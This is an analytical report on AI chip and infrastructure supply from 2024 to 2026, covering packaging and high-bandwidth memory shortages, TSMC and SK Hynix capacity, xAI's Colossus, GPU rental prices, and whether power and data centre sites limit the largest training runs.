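| Component | Last quarter of 2024 | First quarter of 2025 | Last quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 98% | 99% | 84% |
| High-bandwidth memory, by value | 64% | 85% | 97% |

The quarterly estimates are less reliable than the annual ones because they depend on exactly when each company used its components. Epoch warns that this especially affects its estimates for CoWoS in the first quarter of 2025 and for memory in the last quarter of that year. The annual estimates agree fairly well with those of outside analysts. For example, JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, and Epoch's estimate is 187,000.

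Memory became scarce partly because each chip needed much more of it. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, while its B300, which made up most of the company's unit sales by the end of 2025, has 288. World sales of HBM roughly doubled, from $18 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in 2025, but the memory makers SK Hynix and Micron had still sold out by the second half of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of the four designers' component spending rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025.

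Stockpiling made the shortage somewhat worse. Nvidia told investors that it was "ordering to secure long lead-time components", and had $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. On Epoch's central assumptions, about $1.4 billion of this was HBM, the memory used in AI chips, equal to an eighth of the world's quarterly production.

Memory has taken longer to recover than packaging did. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to continue through 2027 and says that major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

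### Logic wafers were tight, but mostly went elsewhere

The four designers used only about 7% of the world's advanced logic wafers in 2024 and 10% in 2025, according to estimates in Epoch's methodology. Apple probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four together.

The other 90% were not necessarily idle. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says logic, packaging and memory have all been in tight supply since 2023. For logic, that date seems too early given what Wei said that July, but 5-nanometre capacity was so tight by July 2025 that TSMC was using 7-nanometre lines to support it, while converting some 5-nanometre lines to make 3-nanometre wafers. TSMC could do this because successive processes share 85% to 90% of their tools.

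Epoch calls logic a "softer constraint" because AI companies could get more wafers by outbidding makers of phones and PCs, without waiting for a new factory. An H100 sold for around $30,000, while Epoch estimates that all the components in an H200, an H100 with more memory, cost about $3,480. Nvidia could have paid several times as much for its wafers and still made a large profit. But extra wafers would have been little use without more packaging and memory.

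### Why Epoch's packaging figures differ

Epoch AI has published several figures for the share of CoWoS capacity that the four designers used in 2025. The share is over 90% in one analysis, 80% to 85% in the announcement of the components explorer, and 87% in the explorer's methodology.

The lower range covers only the last three quarters of the year, after TSMC's new capacity had eased the shortage. Including the first quarter, when the four used 99%, raises the annual figure to 87%.

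The rest of the difference probably comes mainly from the supply estimate. The analysis that found over 90% compares chips sold in 2025 with the packaging capacity of about eight weeks earlier. Capacity was growing quickly, so the supply for that earlier period was between 580,000 and 625,000 wafers, while the explorer's figures imply about 644,000. If the four designers used 87% of 644,000 wafers, they used about 560,000, or 90% to 97% of the smaller supply. Epoch also treated unfinished chips differently in the two calculations, so the match may be partly luck.

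The same explanation applies to logic, where the earlier analysis gives 12% and the explorer gives 10%. The analysis assumes a lag of sixteen weeks instead of ten, so it divides by 3.2 million to 3.5 million wafers, while the explorer's quarterly estimates add up to 3.8 million.

This affects how much packaging capacity seemed to be left, but not the order in which the components ran short. Even if 80% to 85% had been the figure for the whole year, the remainder would not measure spare capacity, because it would include chips from other designers and errors in the estimates as well as any unused capacity.

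### When OpenAI ran out of GPUs

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, close to the peak of the packaging shortage. At first only subscribers who paid $200 a month could use it. Sam Altman said OpenAI had been growing a lot and was "out of GPUs", as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has run out of GPUs, says Sam Altman* (2025) reports. He said the company would add tens of thousands of GPUs the following week and then offer the model to its $20-a-month subscribers.

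OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.5 when the delay occurred, but it lacked the hardware to run such a large model for millions of people. The delay is sometimes cited as evidence that a lack of chips was holding back the largest models, but it did not prevent this one from being trained. TechSpot (2025) reports that users of the older GPT-4o had noticed slow responses in the preceding weeks, and that OpenAI already had the new GPUs and was about to install them. At least part of the delay therefore came from getting chips running after they had been manufactured.

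At the end of 2024, OpenAI had about 390,000 H100 equivalents. In a hundred days, these could have performed about 1.2e27 FLOP, two and a half times as much as Grok 3's training run, the largest known at the time. OpenAI therefore had enough GPUs for a record training run even though it didn't have enough to serve its customers.

### What a determined buyer could get

When AI companies already take nearly all of a component, bidding more can't increase the supply much, but it can give one company a larger share, which is what matters for the size of a single training run. Nvidia raised its share of the world's HBM from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, and its spending on memory nearly tripled while the market doubled.

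Nearly all of Nvidia's gain in memory share came from buyers other than the big American designers, whose share fell from about a third to a tenth. The other three American designers kept a combined share of about 20%, which suggests that Nvidia wasn't simply outbidding everyone else. Many of the buyers that lost share were Chinese companies, which American export controls cut off in December 2024. They had stocked up beforehand, and Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China that month, worth around $1.4 billion. The controls explain much of why memory was available to meet Nvidia's demand.

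Export controls also left finished chips unused during the shortage. According to Epoch AI, Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025 and was probably keeping them for Chinese customers until it had permission to export them. An H200 calculates as fast as an H100, so in a hundred days at 35% utilisation, 700,000 of them could perform about 2.1e27 FLOP. That is four times as much as the record at the time, Grok 4's training run.

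But running them would have taken about 1.2 gigawatts, at 1,700 watts for each chip and its supporting equipment. That is more than the whole New Carlisle site had in September 2026. A developer with that much power available would probably have preferred to use it for newer chips, which do more computation for the same electricity.

### Colossus as a test

The best test of whether the shortage limited the largest training run came in 2024, when Elon Musk's xAI attempted a much larger one. xAI was barely a year old, had no large cloud business and was buying H100s while TSMC was still telling customers that it couldn't package enough chips. If every developer's largest run had already been close to the maximum that supply allowed, a newcomer should not have been able to overtake them all.

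xAI says it built the first phase of its Colossus data centre in Memphis, with 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, in 122 days and doubled the GPU count in another 92. At 35% utilisation, 100,000 H100s perform about 3e26 FLOP in a hundred days. The largest known training runs in August 2024 used around 5e25 FLOP, so this one site could support a run six times as large, or twelve times as large after the expansion.

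xAI then used that capacity. Grok 3, released in February 2025, took about 4.6e26 FLOP, or nine times as much as the largest known runs of the previous August. The record would have risen somewhat in those six months anyway. At four- to fivefold growth a year it would have reached about 1.1e26, so Grok 3 was around four times above the trend. This assumes that no competitor had already done a larger run in secret.

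xAI did not need an extraordinary share of the world's chips to do this. Epoch expected Nvidia to ship about 2 million H100s in 2024, so the first phase of Colossus took about 5% of a year's supply. At $30,000 each, the chips cost around $3 billion. Google, which had about a third of the world's AI computing power at the start of 2024, could have assembled as much hardware, and so could OpenAI, whose fleet at the end of the year was nearly four times the size of Colossus's first phase. Their chips were busy with other work and probably spread over many sites, but that was the result of their own decisions about what to build and how to use it.

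Musk had some advantages that other newcomers lacked. In June 2024 the press reported on internal Nvidia emails showing that he had redirected thousands of GPUs from Tesla to xAI and his social network, X. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to switch them on. A shortage does not prevent this kind of reallocation, but few people control a second company with chips on order. The 122 days also cover only construction. xAI must have arranged to buy the GPUs before it could install them, so the time from decision to training run was longer.

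Colossus shows that a developer could get well ahead of the trend during a shortage, but only up to a limit. A run a hundred times larger than the record of August 2024 would have needed about 1.7 million H100s for a hundred days, over four-fifths of what Nvidia was expected to ship that year. No buyer could have obtained that many at close to the usual price. Several developers could perhaps have each built a cluster the size of Colossus at once, though five sites of 200,000 H100s would have taken half of the year's supply.

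xAI could not easily repeat the feat either. Grok 3 had already used about three-quarters of what Colossus 1 could do in a hundred days. To get that far ahead again, xAI needed several times as many chips, and by then the memory for them was running short.

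## How much more chip output AI can obtain

xAI built Colossus during a shortage by buying about 5% of a year's H100s. Whether somebody could repeat that on a much larger scale depends partly on how many more AI chips the industry can make. It can make more within months by making fewer chips for phones and PCs. Once AI has taken over that capacity, supply can grow only as fast as companies build factories and improve their designs.

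### Wafers that still go into phones

In 2026, AI companies began competing directly with phone makers for TSMC's 3-nanometre process. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use an older 5-nanometre-class process, but their successor, Rubin, uses 3-nanometre wafers, as do the latest chips from Google and Amazon. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027.

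The SemiAnalysis figure isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's much lower figure for 2025, which put AI's share of advanced logic at about 12% (or 10% in a later estimate). Epoch's figure is four designers' share of all the world's 3- to 5-nanometre wafers. The SemiAnalysis figure covers a single process at TSMC and includes the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers as well as the accelerators.

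At the end of 2025 TSMC was making about 400,000 wafers a quarter on its 3-nanometre process. At that rate, 60% of a year's output is about 960,000 wafers, or roughly 25% of the 3.8 million 3- to 5-nanometre wafers the world made in 2025. The true share is probably higher, because this estimate leaves out Blackwell, which SemiAnalysis expected to ship in larger numbers than Rubin in 2026.

If all remaining 3-nanometre wafers went to AI chips in 2026, AI's supply of these wafers would rise by two-thirds. That is less than a year's growth at the recent rate, since the computing power of newly sold chips has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. In 2027, starting from an 86% share of the wafers, AI could gain only a sixth more.

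TSMC's 5-nanometre lines could also supply more AI chips. They brought in 28% of the company's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026). Nvidia could keep making Blackwell chips on these lines, and TSMC is converting some of the equipment to 3 nanometres.

SemiAnalysis calculated what AI would gain if phone sales fell. Phone makers were due to receive 437,000 3-nanometre wafers in 2026, and a quarter of that is

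437,000 × 0.25 ≈ 109,000 wafers

Chiam and colleagues estimate that TSMC could turn these wafers into about 700,000 Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7s. They don't show how they converted wafers to chips, but their estimate implies only six or seven Rubins per wafer. If TSMC could get twice as many from each wafer, the total would be about 1.4 million Rubins.

Broadcom's third-quarter shipments, which had the computing power of 2 million H100s, consisted of roughly 800,000 TPUs, according to Epoch AI, so each TPU was equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. Making 1.5 million more TPUs from the phone wafers would therefore add about 3.8 million H100 equivalents. If world sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, from 13 million to about 33 million H100 equivalents, that would add 12% to the total. But a single developer that obtained all of these TPUs would have more than twice OpenAI's fleet at the end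 of 2025, enough for a hundred-day training run 22 times the size of Grok 4's.

Capacity freed by a phone maker's cancelled order could produce finished AI chips in about four months, based on Epoch's sixteen-week lag between logic and finished accelerator.

SemiAnalysis expected phone sales to fall by a little over 10% in 2026, but TSMC's results don't yet show phone makers giving up much chip output. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports that TSMC's smartphone revenue rose 10% between the second and third quarters. Some of that rise may be seasonal, since new phones usually appear in the autumn, and some of the revenue came from the newer 2-nanometre process. Phone makers had already planned to move to 2 nanometres, which is part of the reason SemiAnalysis expects AI's share of 3-nanometre wafers to rise so much in 2027.

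### Memory for the extra chips

The extra accelerators would also need high-bandwidth memory. Each Rubin has 288 gigabytes, the same as Nvidia's B300, so 700,000 of them need

700,000 × 288 gigabytes × 8 bits per byte ≈ 1.6 billion gigabits

SemiAnalysis's estimates imply that total demand for HBM in 2026 is around 35 billion gigabits, so memory makers would have to produce almost 5% more HBM. HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and the ratio is approaching four with the latest version, HBM4. To make the extra HBM, memory makers would therefore have to give up 5 to 6.5 billion gigabits of ordinary memory, or between 1% and 2% of world demand.

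That much is physically possible, but the memory makers have little reason to do it. HBM used to be more profitable than ordinary memory, but ordinary memory prices rose so sharply that margins caught up with those on HBM contracts, and in some cases passed them. SemiAnalysis thinks buyers would have to pay more than the contracted price to get additional HBM. AI servers also need a lot of ordinary memory. Nvidia's Vera processor, which accompanies Rubin, has three times as much as its predecessor.

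Weak sales of consumer electronics would free up capacity for less HBM than SemiAnalysis's comparison suggests. It calculates that a 25% fall in consumer shipments would release about 28 billion gigabits of ordinary memory, equal in bits to nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand. But HBM needs three to four times as much wafer capacity per bit, so the same wafers would meet only 20% to 27% of that demand. SemiAnalysis expects a smaller fall, of 10% to 15%, and thinks the memory makers have already planned for it.

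Memory makers could shift only a limited amount of production to HBM. By SemiAnalysis's numbers, HBM already takes roughly a quarter of the wafer capacity used for DRAM, which includes both HBM and ordinary memory. Using all of that capacity for HBM would raise HBM output about fourfold and leave none for the ordinary memory in servers, phones and PCs. Second Thoughts cites a forecast that AI will use 69% of DRAM manufacturing capacity in 2027, a share that must include much of the ordinary memory in AI servers.

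The latest statements from SK Hynix, the leading HBM supplier, suggest that buyers want far more memory than they can get. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) reports that the company told investors in October its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029. SK Hynix has signed long-term contracts with 14 major customers, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. The claim about 2029 is weaker because it includes orders that customers are still discussing.

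SK Hynix also said requests for HBM were more than double what it could supply. As with packaging in 2023, some customers may be asking for more than they need. The contracts are better evidence because they require deposits, as 董 (2026) explains in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*.

Accelerator designers can partly offset the shortage by using less memory per chip. According to SK Hynix, some customers are considering stacks of eight layers instead of twelve so that they can build more accelerators from a limited supply. An eight-layer stack would hold a third less memory if its layers had the same capacity, but SK Hynix expects denser layers to make up much of the difference. The number of HBM stacks therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on the number of accelerators. However, an accelerator with less memory can hold less of a model, so developers may need more accelerators for the same work.

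TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026) argues instead that the difficulty in 2026 is getting memory certified for Nvidia's chips rather than making enough of it. Nvidia certified three suppliers of HBM4 in June, but early estimates gave SK Hynix 60% to 70% of the Rubin orders. Certification helps explain which supplier gets the orders, but not why customers are asking SK Hynix, which is already certified, for twice what it can make.

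Packaging, the main bottleneck until early 2025, has become less of a problem. TechSoda cites a projection that TSMC's packaging shortfall would shrink from about 20% at the start of 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year. TSMC also has little reason to build more packaging capacity than it needs for the wafers it can supply.

### How long new factories take

TSMC can't quickly increase its 3-nanometre output because it has run out of clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chipmaking machines operate. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues expected this to keep supply below demand for two more years.

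The dates TSMC gave in October are consistent with that. NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026) reports that a new 3-nanometre plant in Tainan should start production in the first half of 2027 and a second Arizona plant in the third quarter. TSMC has decided to add another plant in Tainan, which it expects to open in the first half of 2028, and its second Japanese plant is due the same year. The Arizona building is finished, but TSMC still needs most of a year to install the equipment and begin production.

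A new plant takes even longer to affect the size of a training run. If the first of these Tainan plants starts production in May 2027, the first model trained on its chips would be finished around March 2028. That allows sixteen weeks to turn the logic into accelerators, three months to install them and a hundred days to train the model.

The supply of lithography machines may slow the expansion further, since Patel expects ASML to raise its output only slowly. TSMC used to have four or five plants under construction at a time and is now trying to build and equip around 20 at once, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*.

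TSMC has become much more willing to spend. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that the company plans capital expenditure of $60 billion to $64 billion for 2026. In January it had announced $52 billion to $56 billion. It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September, so to reach even the bottom of its current range it would have to spend more than $19 billion in the last quarter, 40% more than in the third. Goldman Sachs expects it to spend $85 billion in 2027, and UBS expects $90 billion.

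Meanwhile, TSMC has got more out of its existing plants. It earned about $8 billion from 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, they made up 33% of wafer revenue, or around $13 billion if wafers account for 85% of the company's sales. Higher prices may explain some of this increase, but TSMC has also added capacity by converting 5-nanometre equipment and moving work between plants.

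TSMC still worries about building too much. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*, Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI hardware, said the company would go bankrupt if it built a factory without a customer and used less than 80% of it. That seems exaggerated, since TSMC's operating margin was 58.7% in the third quarter of 2026, but an empty plant would be an expensive mistake.

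C.C. Wei said in November 2025 that TSMC's advanced capacity was about three times too small, according to Tom's Hardware (2025). A year later he still saw far more AI demand than TSMC could meet, but Exame's *TSMC tem lucro recorde com IA* (2026) quotes him as saying the company was planning prudently for 2027. He said he was worried that expensive components and a weak economy could reduce sales of consumer products. 聯合新聞網's *台積電法說會／全年美元營收估增44% AI 需求強勁、2奈米加速放量* (2026) reports that TSMC also sent teams to America to check that its customers' data centres were being built and would have power. The teams returned with good news, and Wei said TSMC would expand at full speed.

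Memory plants are on a similar schedule. SK Hynix expects its newest plant, M15X in Cheongju, to reach full capacity by the end of 2026, and the first of its plants in Yongin to increase production in 2027. It plans to invest significantly more that year, but expects demand to exceed supply through 2030 because new plants take a long time to build and the most advanced memory is difficult to make. The company has warned that more plants won't increase output proportionally, since HBM uses more of their capacity and finer circuits add fewer bits per wafer than they once did.

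SK Hynix has the money to expand faster, but its building plans are cautious. Its operating margin was 80% in the third quarter of 2026, and it announced that it would return about 100 trillion won ($75 billion) to shareholders for the year (SK hynix, 2026). *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* (권 and 박, 2026) reports that the company is putting up factory buildings ahead of schedule but will open the clean rooms in stages and install equipment only as demand requires. Having the buildings ready shortens the wait for new supply if demand holds up, and holding off on equipment protects the company from a glut.

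### How fast the world's computing power is growing

The total stock of AI chips grows at a different rate from the number added each year, though people often confuse the two. The stock roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's sales surged after ChatGPT.

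The table starts with the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 13 million of them during that year. It then shows the total if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year and if they stay at 13 million a year. All numbers are in millions of H100 equivalents, and retired chips are not subtracted.

| End of year | Sold that year, growing 2.5-fold | Total | Growth in total | Total if sales stay at 13 million | Growth in total |
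|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 13 | 20 | about 3-fold | 20 | about 3-fold |
| 2026 | 33 | 53 | 2.6-fold | 33 | 1.7-fold |
| 2027 | 81 | 134 | 2.5-fold | 46 | 1.4-fold |

The stock's growth rate gradually approaches that of yearly sales, so one would expect growth to fall from threefold to 2.6-fold even without new obstacles to chip production in 2026. Epoch's own figure for growth in the world's computing capacity over the latest year is also 2.6-fold.

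Epoch finds some evidence that sales growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown isn't statistically significant. Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by July 2026, so any slowdown could be a pause before the new generation. Better designs also add computing power without as many extra wafers. Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the combined computing power of the TPUs it shipped doubled.

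At these rates, the world's chip supply could support growth in the largest training run for several years. A year's new chips could have repeated Grok 4's training about 80 times in a hundred days. If the largest run grows fivefold a year while chip sales grow 2.5-fold, that number halves every year and reaches one after about six years. A single developer would struggle to get enough chips much sooner, because it would have to take an ever larger share from other buyers.

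### Prices and rationing in 2026

By the spring of 2026, developers and their customers were struggling to get enough computing power. In March, SemiAnalysis asked every small GPU cloud company it knew for a small cluster, and all of them were sold out.

Late that month, heavy users of Anthropic's Claude began complaining that they were reaching their five-hour usage limits within 20 minutes. According to Scientific American, Anthropic made sessions count faster against the limits at peak hours and stopped some outside tools from using its flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began shutting down its video service, Sora, as the number of developers using its coding assistant each week grew to four million.

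Heim said AI companies would currently rather limit usage than raise prices. He also cited reports that research and development uses around 60% of their computing power. If so, they may be limiting customers' usage to protect their research, and usage limits are weak evidence that they lack the chips for a larger training run.

Rental prices give a broader picture, though the measures conflict. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that between January and October, rental prices rose 35% for the H100, 160% for the newer H200 and 120% for the newer B200. The firm invests in AI companies, but the data came from a separate provider, Ornn. Old chips normally become cheaper as better ones appear, so the H100's increase suggests that buyers couldn't get enough of the newer chips.

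Prices did not rise steadily. According to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), which uses the same data, H100 and B200 rents fell about 23% below their January level during the first quarter, and H100 rents started rising only in May. But SemiAnalysis wrote in mid-March that prices for short-notice rentals were still rising, even for the H100's generation. The Russian report also gives larger increases for the H100 and smaller ones for the H200 than Asianet Newsable does, apparently because it presents a comparison with normal depreciation as the rise since January.

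Estimates of the rental price of the same chip in the same week vary with what is measured. In mid-October, an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those prices, the 246 million H100-hours behind Grok 4 would cost about $670 million or $870 million, compared with Epoch's estimate of $490 million. A large developer could afford either amount, but it would also have to find enough chips.

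The GPU rental market has shown a few signs of easing since the summer. H200 rents fell by about a quarter after a sharp rise in late May, but later recovered and were climbing again in October. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that the B300's price fell 5.7% to $10.85 an hour in the week to 28 November, while B200, H100 and H200 prices rose. A one-week fall in the price of one model is weak evidence that the wider market is easing.

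SK Hynix's finance chief said large companies are looking more closely at the returns on their AI projects and the timing of their investments, according to Mediafax's *Cererea pentru cipurile AI este de două ori mai mare decât oferta* (2026). That could eventually weaken demand, although he still expected AI investment to continue.

The clearest case of unused capacity is Colossus 1, which xAI rented to Anthropic. Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year for it and part of Colossus 2, a price that Epoch AI notes may include a large premium. xAI had chips to spare, but chips were so scarce across the market that Anthropic agreed to pay a competitor more per year than it had spent on all its computing in 2025.

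## Whether power and data centre sites are the limit

When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, it got chips that were already running in a building with power and cooling. A company that buys new chips also needs a site with both, which can take longer to prepare than the chips take to make. In late 2025 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that a shortage of ready sites was his company's main problem. If every developer has the same problem, more chips won't make a larger training run possible.

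### From power station to chip

A data centre usually gets its electricity from a power station through high-voltage transmission lines. The local utility has to connect the site to those lines, and may have to strengthen them first. Transformers then lower the voltage in stages until the servers can use it. Almost all of the energy turns into heat, so the building also needs enough cooling to remove it. Different companies handle these steps, and a delay in any one can hold up the whole site.

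Power stations are among the slowest parts to build. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the most recent American plants above 3 gigawatts had taken around five years, although it thought gas or solar power could expand the supply within three to five years of deciding to do so. However, Cipher's *Here are four fast solutions in the current ‘race’ for power* reports that gas turbine supply chains are backlogged until 2030.

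A new site can draw on existing power stations instead, but then it has to wait for a grid connection. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data centre market, the wait was up to seven years in March 2025, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Buying electricity directly from a power station can also lead to disputes. Amazon has a campus beside a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and a contract for up to 960 megawatts of the plant's output. Two utilities objected that this let Amazon avoid paying its share of the cost of the grid, and tried to limit the supply to 300 megawatts.

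Construction itself is quicker. Among the sites Epoch AI had tracked by late 2025, reaching a gigawatt took 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction. But Epoch includes sites only once construction has started, so this range leaves out projects still waiting for permission or a grid connection.

A data centre's cooling can lag behind its chips. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that a satellite image showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling at Colossus 2 when Musk announced that it had reached a gigawatt. Epoch AI estimates that the site could power 239 megawatts of computing equipment in January 2026 and 946 megawatts in June.

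### Chips that Microsoft could not plug in

Techzine's *Satya Nadella* reports that Brad Gerstner, host of the BG2 podcast, asked Nadella and Sam Altman whether they agreed with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that there was no chance of a surplus of computing in the next two or three years. Nadella answered that his problem was power. TechRadar quotes him as saying he had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" because he lacked "warm shells", meaning buildings with power and cooling ready for servers.

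Microsoft therefore lacked finished buildings close to a power supply, which is a narrower problem than a national shortage of electricity. The remark is fairly credible because it is embarrassing to admit to leaving expensive chips in storage. That March, CSIS had made the broader claim that hyperscalers in general could not get enough electricity for the chips they already had. CSIS's *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI* also calls rapid access to electricity "by far the most pressing need" in American AI.

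Chips in storage are a literal hardware overhang. Nadella did not say how many Microsoft had stored. Epoch's figures imply that about 4 million of the H100 equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025 were not yet in operation, but many of those were probably being shipped or installed rather than waiting for electricity.

Even a large stock of unpowered chips would not allow a sudden jump in training, because the chips would become useful only as fast as data centres could be finished. At the rate Colossus 2 uses electricity, the 1.65 million H100 equivalents needed for a training run ten times the size of Grok 4's would take about 1.4 gigawatts, not counting cooling. That is more than any site Epoch tracked had in November 2026.

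A small stock of idle chips doesn't prove that power is plentiful. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) points out that companies expecting to be short of power will order fewer chips. A power shortage could therefore hold back the largest training runs without leaving much hardware in storage.

### Paying for power sooner

Developers can often shorten the wait by spending more, because power is cheap compared with the chips. In 2024 Epoch expected the infrastructure needed to power a training run to cost about 40% as much as the GPUs by 2030. On that estimate, a developer that spends $10 billion on GPUs spends another $4 billion on powering them. Paying double for power would raise the total by 29%, from $14 billion to $18 billion.

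That can be worth paying to start sooner. At Amodei's price, a company that opens a gigawatt site a year early gains $10 billion to $15 billion worth of computing.

xAI took this approach in Memphis. According to CSIS, it faced a long wait for power from the grid and rented gas generators that could travel by road. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* says that other people had told the company to expect the site to take 24 months, and that it finished in four. One company's success with rented generators doesn't show that every developer could do the same at once, particularly while new turbines are scarce. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* nevertheless lists a December 2025 article in which Epoch argued that power was less of a bottleneck than people thought.

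Developers can also choose where to build. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* says that companies plan gigawatt sites in states such as Texas because those states have abundant natural gas and less regulation. Building abroad helps less. In 2024 Epoch expected American AI to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, which would be about a quarter of Japan's generating capacity, half of France's and 90% of Britain's. Those countries could still host a few very large sites.

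China shows that plentiful electricity is not enough. Rui Ma, who founded the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI hubs in 2025 and found that people there "treated energy availability as a given", Fortune (2025) reports. Yet Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Horinger had about 150 megawatts for its computing equipment in February 2026, or 16% of what Colossus 2 had in June, so it gets less than half as much computing from each megawatt. Export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, and extra electricity only partly makes up for that.

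### How quickly the largest sites are growing

Epoch AI measures a site by its IT power, the power available to chips, servers and other computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20% to this at hyperscalers' sites and 40% elsewhere. The table shows each site that has held the record for IT power since mid-2024, with the latest entry from Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

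| Date | Largest site | IT power, megawatts | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 237 | 80,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 398 | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 626 | 470,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 910 | 690,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 | 1.1 million |
| November 2026 | New Carlisle | 1,037 | 820,000 |

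The last two figures for H100 equivalents are projections that Epoch AI made in June 2026.

Up to June, the record for electrical power doubled every ten months, with a 90% range of 8 to 13 months. The record for computing power doubled faster, every seven months, because chips also became about 40% more energy-efficient each year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers doubled a little more slowly, every nine months.

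The largest data centre site has doubled in size every seven months, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, while the computing power of newly sold chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If powered sites had been much scarcer than chips, the largest site would probably have grown more slowly. But the companies that own the record sites are among the richest and have the best choice of locations, so smaller operators may have had more trouble finding power.

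Sites have opened only a few months late. In late 2025 Epoch expected New Carlisle to pass a gigawatt of total power in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in July. It later estimated that New Carlisle had done so by late March and Colossus 2 by mid-June. Abilene had 824 megawatts of IT power in November, or about a gigawatt in total. These delays of two to four months are within Epoch's margin of error, since it expects its dates to be within six months of the truth 80% of the time.

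The sites planned for 2028 may point to a slowdown. Epoch expects Colossus 2 to reach about 1.5 gigawatts of IT power in early 2027, which is roughly on trend. Meta's Hyperion, an expanded New Carlisle and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should then set records of 1.7 to 2.3 gigawatts in the first half of 2028, but each would have only about half the power expected from the trend. The planned records imply growth of about 1.5-fold a year, compared with 2.3-fold a year since 2024.

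Epoch considers this weak evidence, since it fitted the earlier trend to only six records, and two of those were New Carlisle breaking its own record. It believes it has found most of the sites that will hold the record through 2028. Still, xAI planned to take Colossus 2 to a gigawatt in 12 months, so a company building that fast could start in 2027 and set a record in 2028.

### A gigawatt as a training run

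Colossus 2 provides a way to convert power into training compute. Dividing its computing power by its IT power gives

1.1 million H100 equivalents ÷ 946 megawatts ≈ 1,160 per megawatt

Over a hundred days at 35% utilisation, that comes to

1,160 × 3e21 ≈ 3.5e24 FLOP per megawatt

A gigawatt of IT power with those chips could therefore support a training run of about 3.5e27 FLOP, seven times Grok 4's training compute. Colossus 2, the largest single site, has slightly less than a gigawatt and could perform about 3.3e27 FLOP. That is six or seven times Grok 4's compute, but only roughly what the record for training compute would have reached by September 2026 if it had kept growing fivefold a year. Anthropic and the software company Cursor also use Colossus 2, so xAI would have to take capacity back from them to do a run that size there.

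The amount of computing per megawatt depends heavily on the chips. Colossus 2 has about 60% more per megawatt than Colossus 1 had in early 2025, when Colossus 1 had only about 720 H100 equivalents per megawatt. New Carlisle has 10% more power than Colossus 2 but, on Epoch's projection, about a quarter less computing.

In a 2024 study, Epoch expected campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030 and calculated that they could support training runs of 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP. Those power figures include cooling and other overheads. With overheads included, New Carlisle's total is about 1.2 gigawatts, so it passed the lower end of the range more than three years early. If its total grew at the slower rate of 1.5-fold a year, it would reach 5 gigawatts in the spring of 2030.

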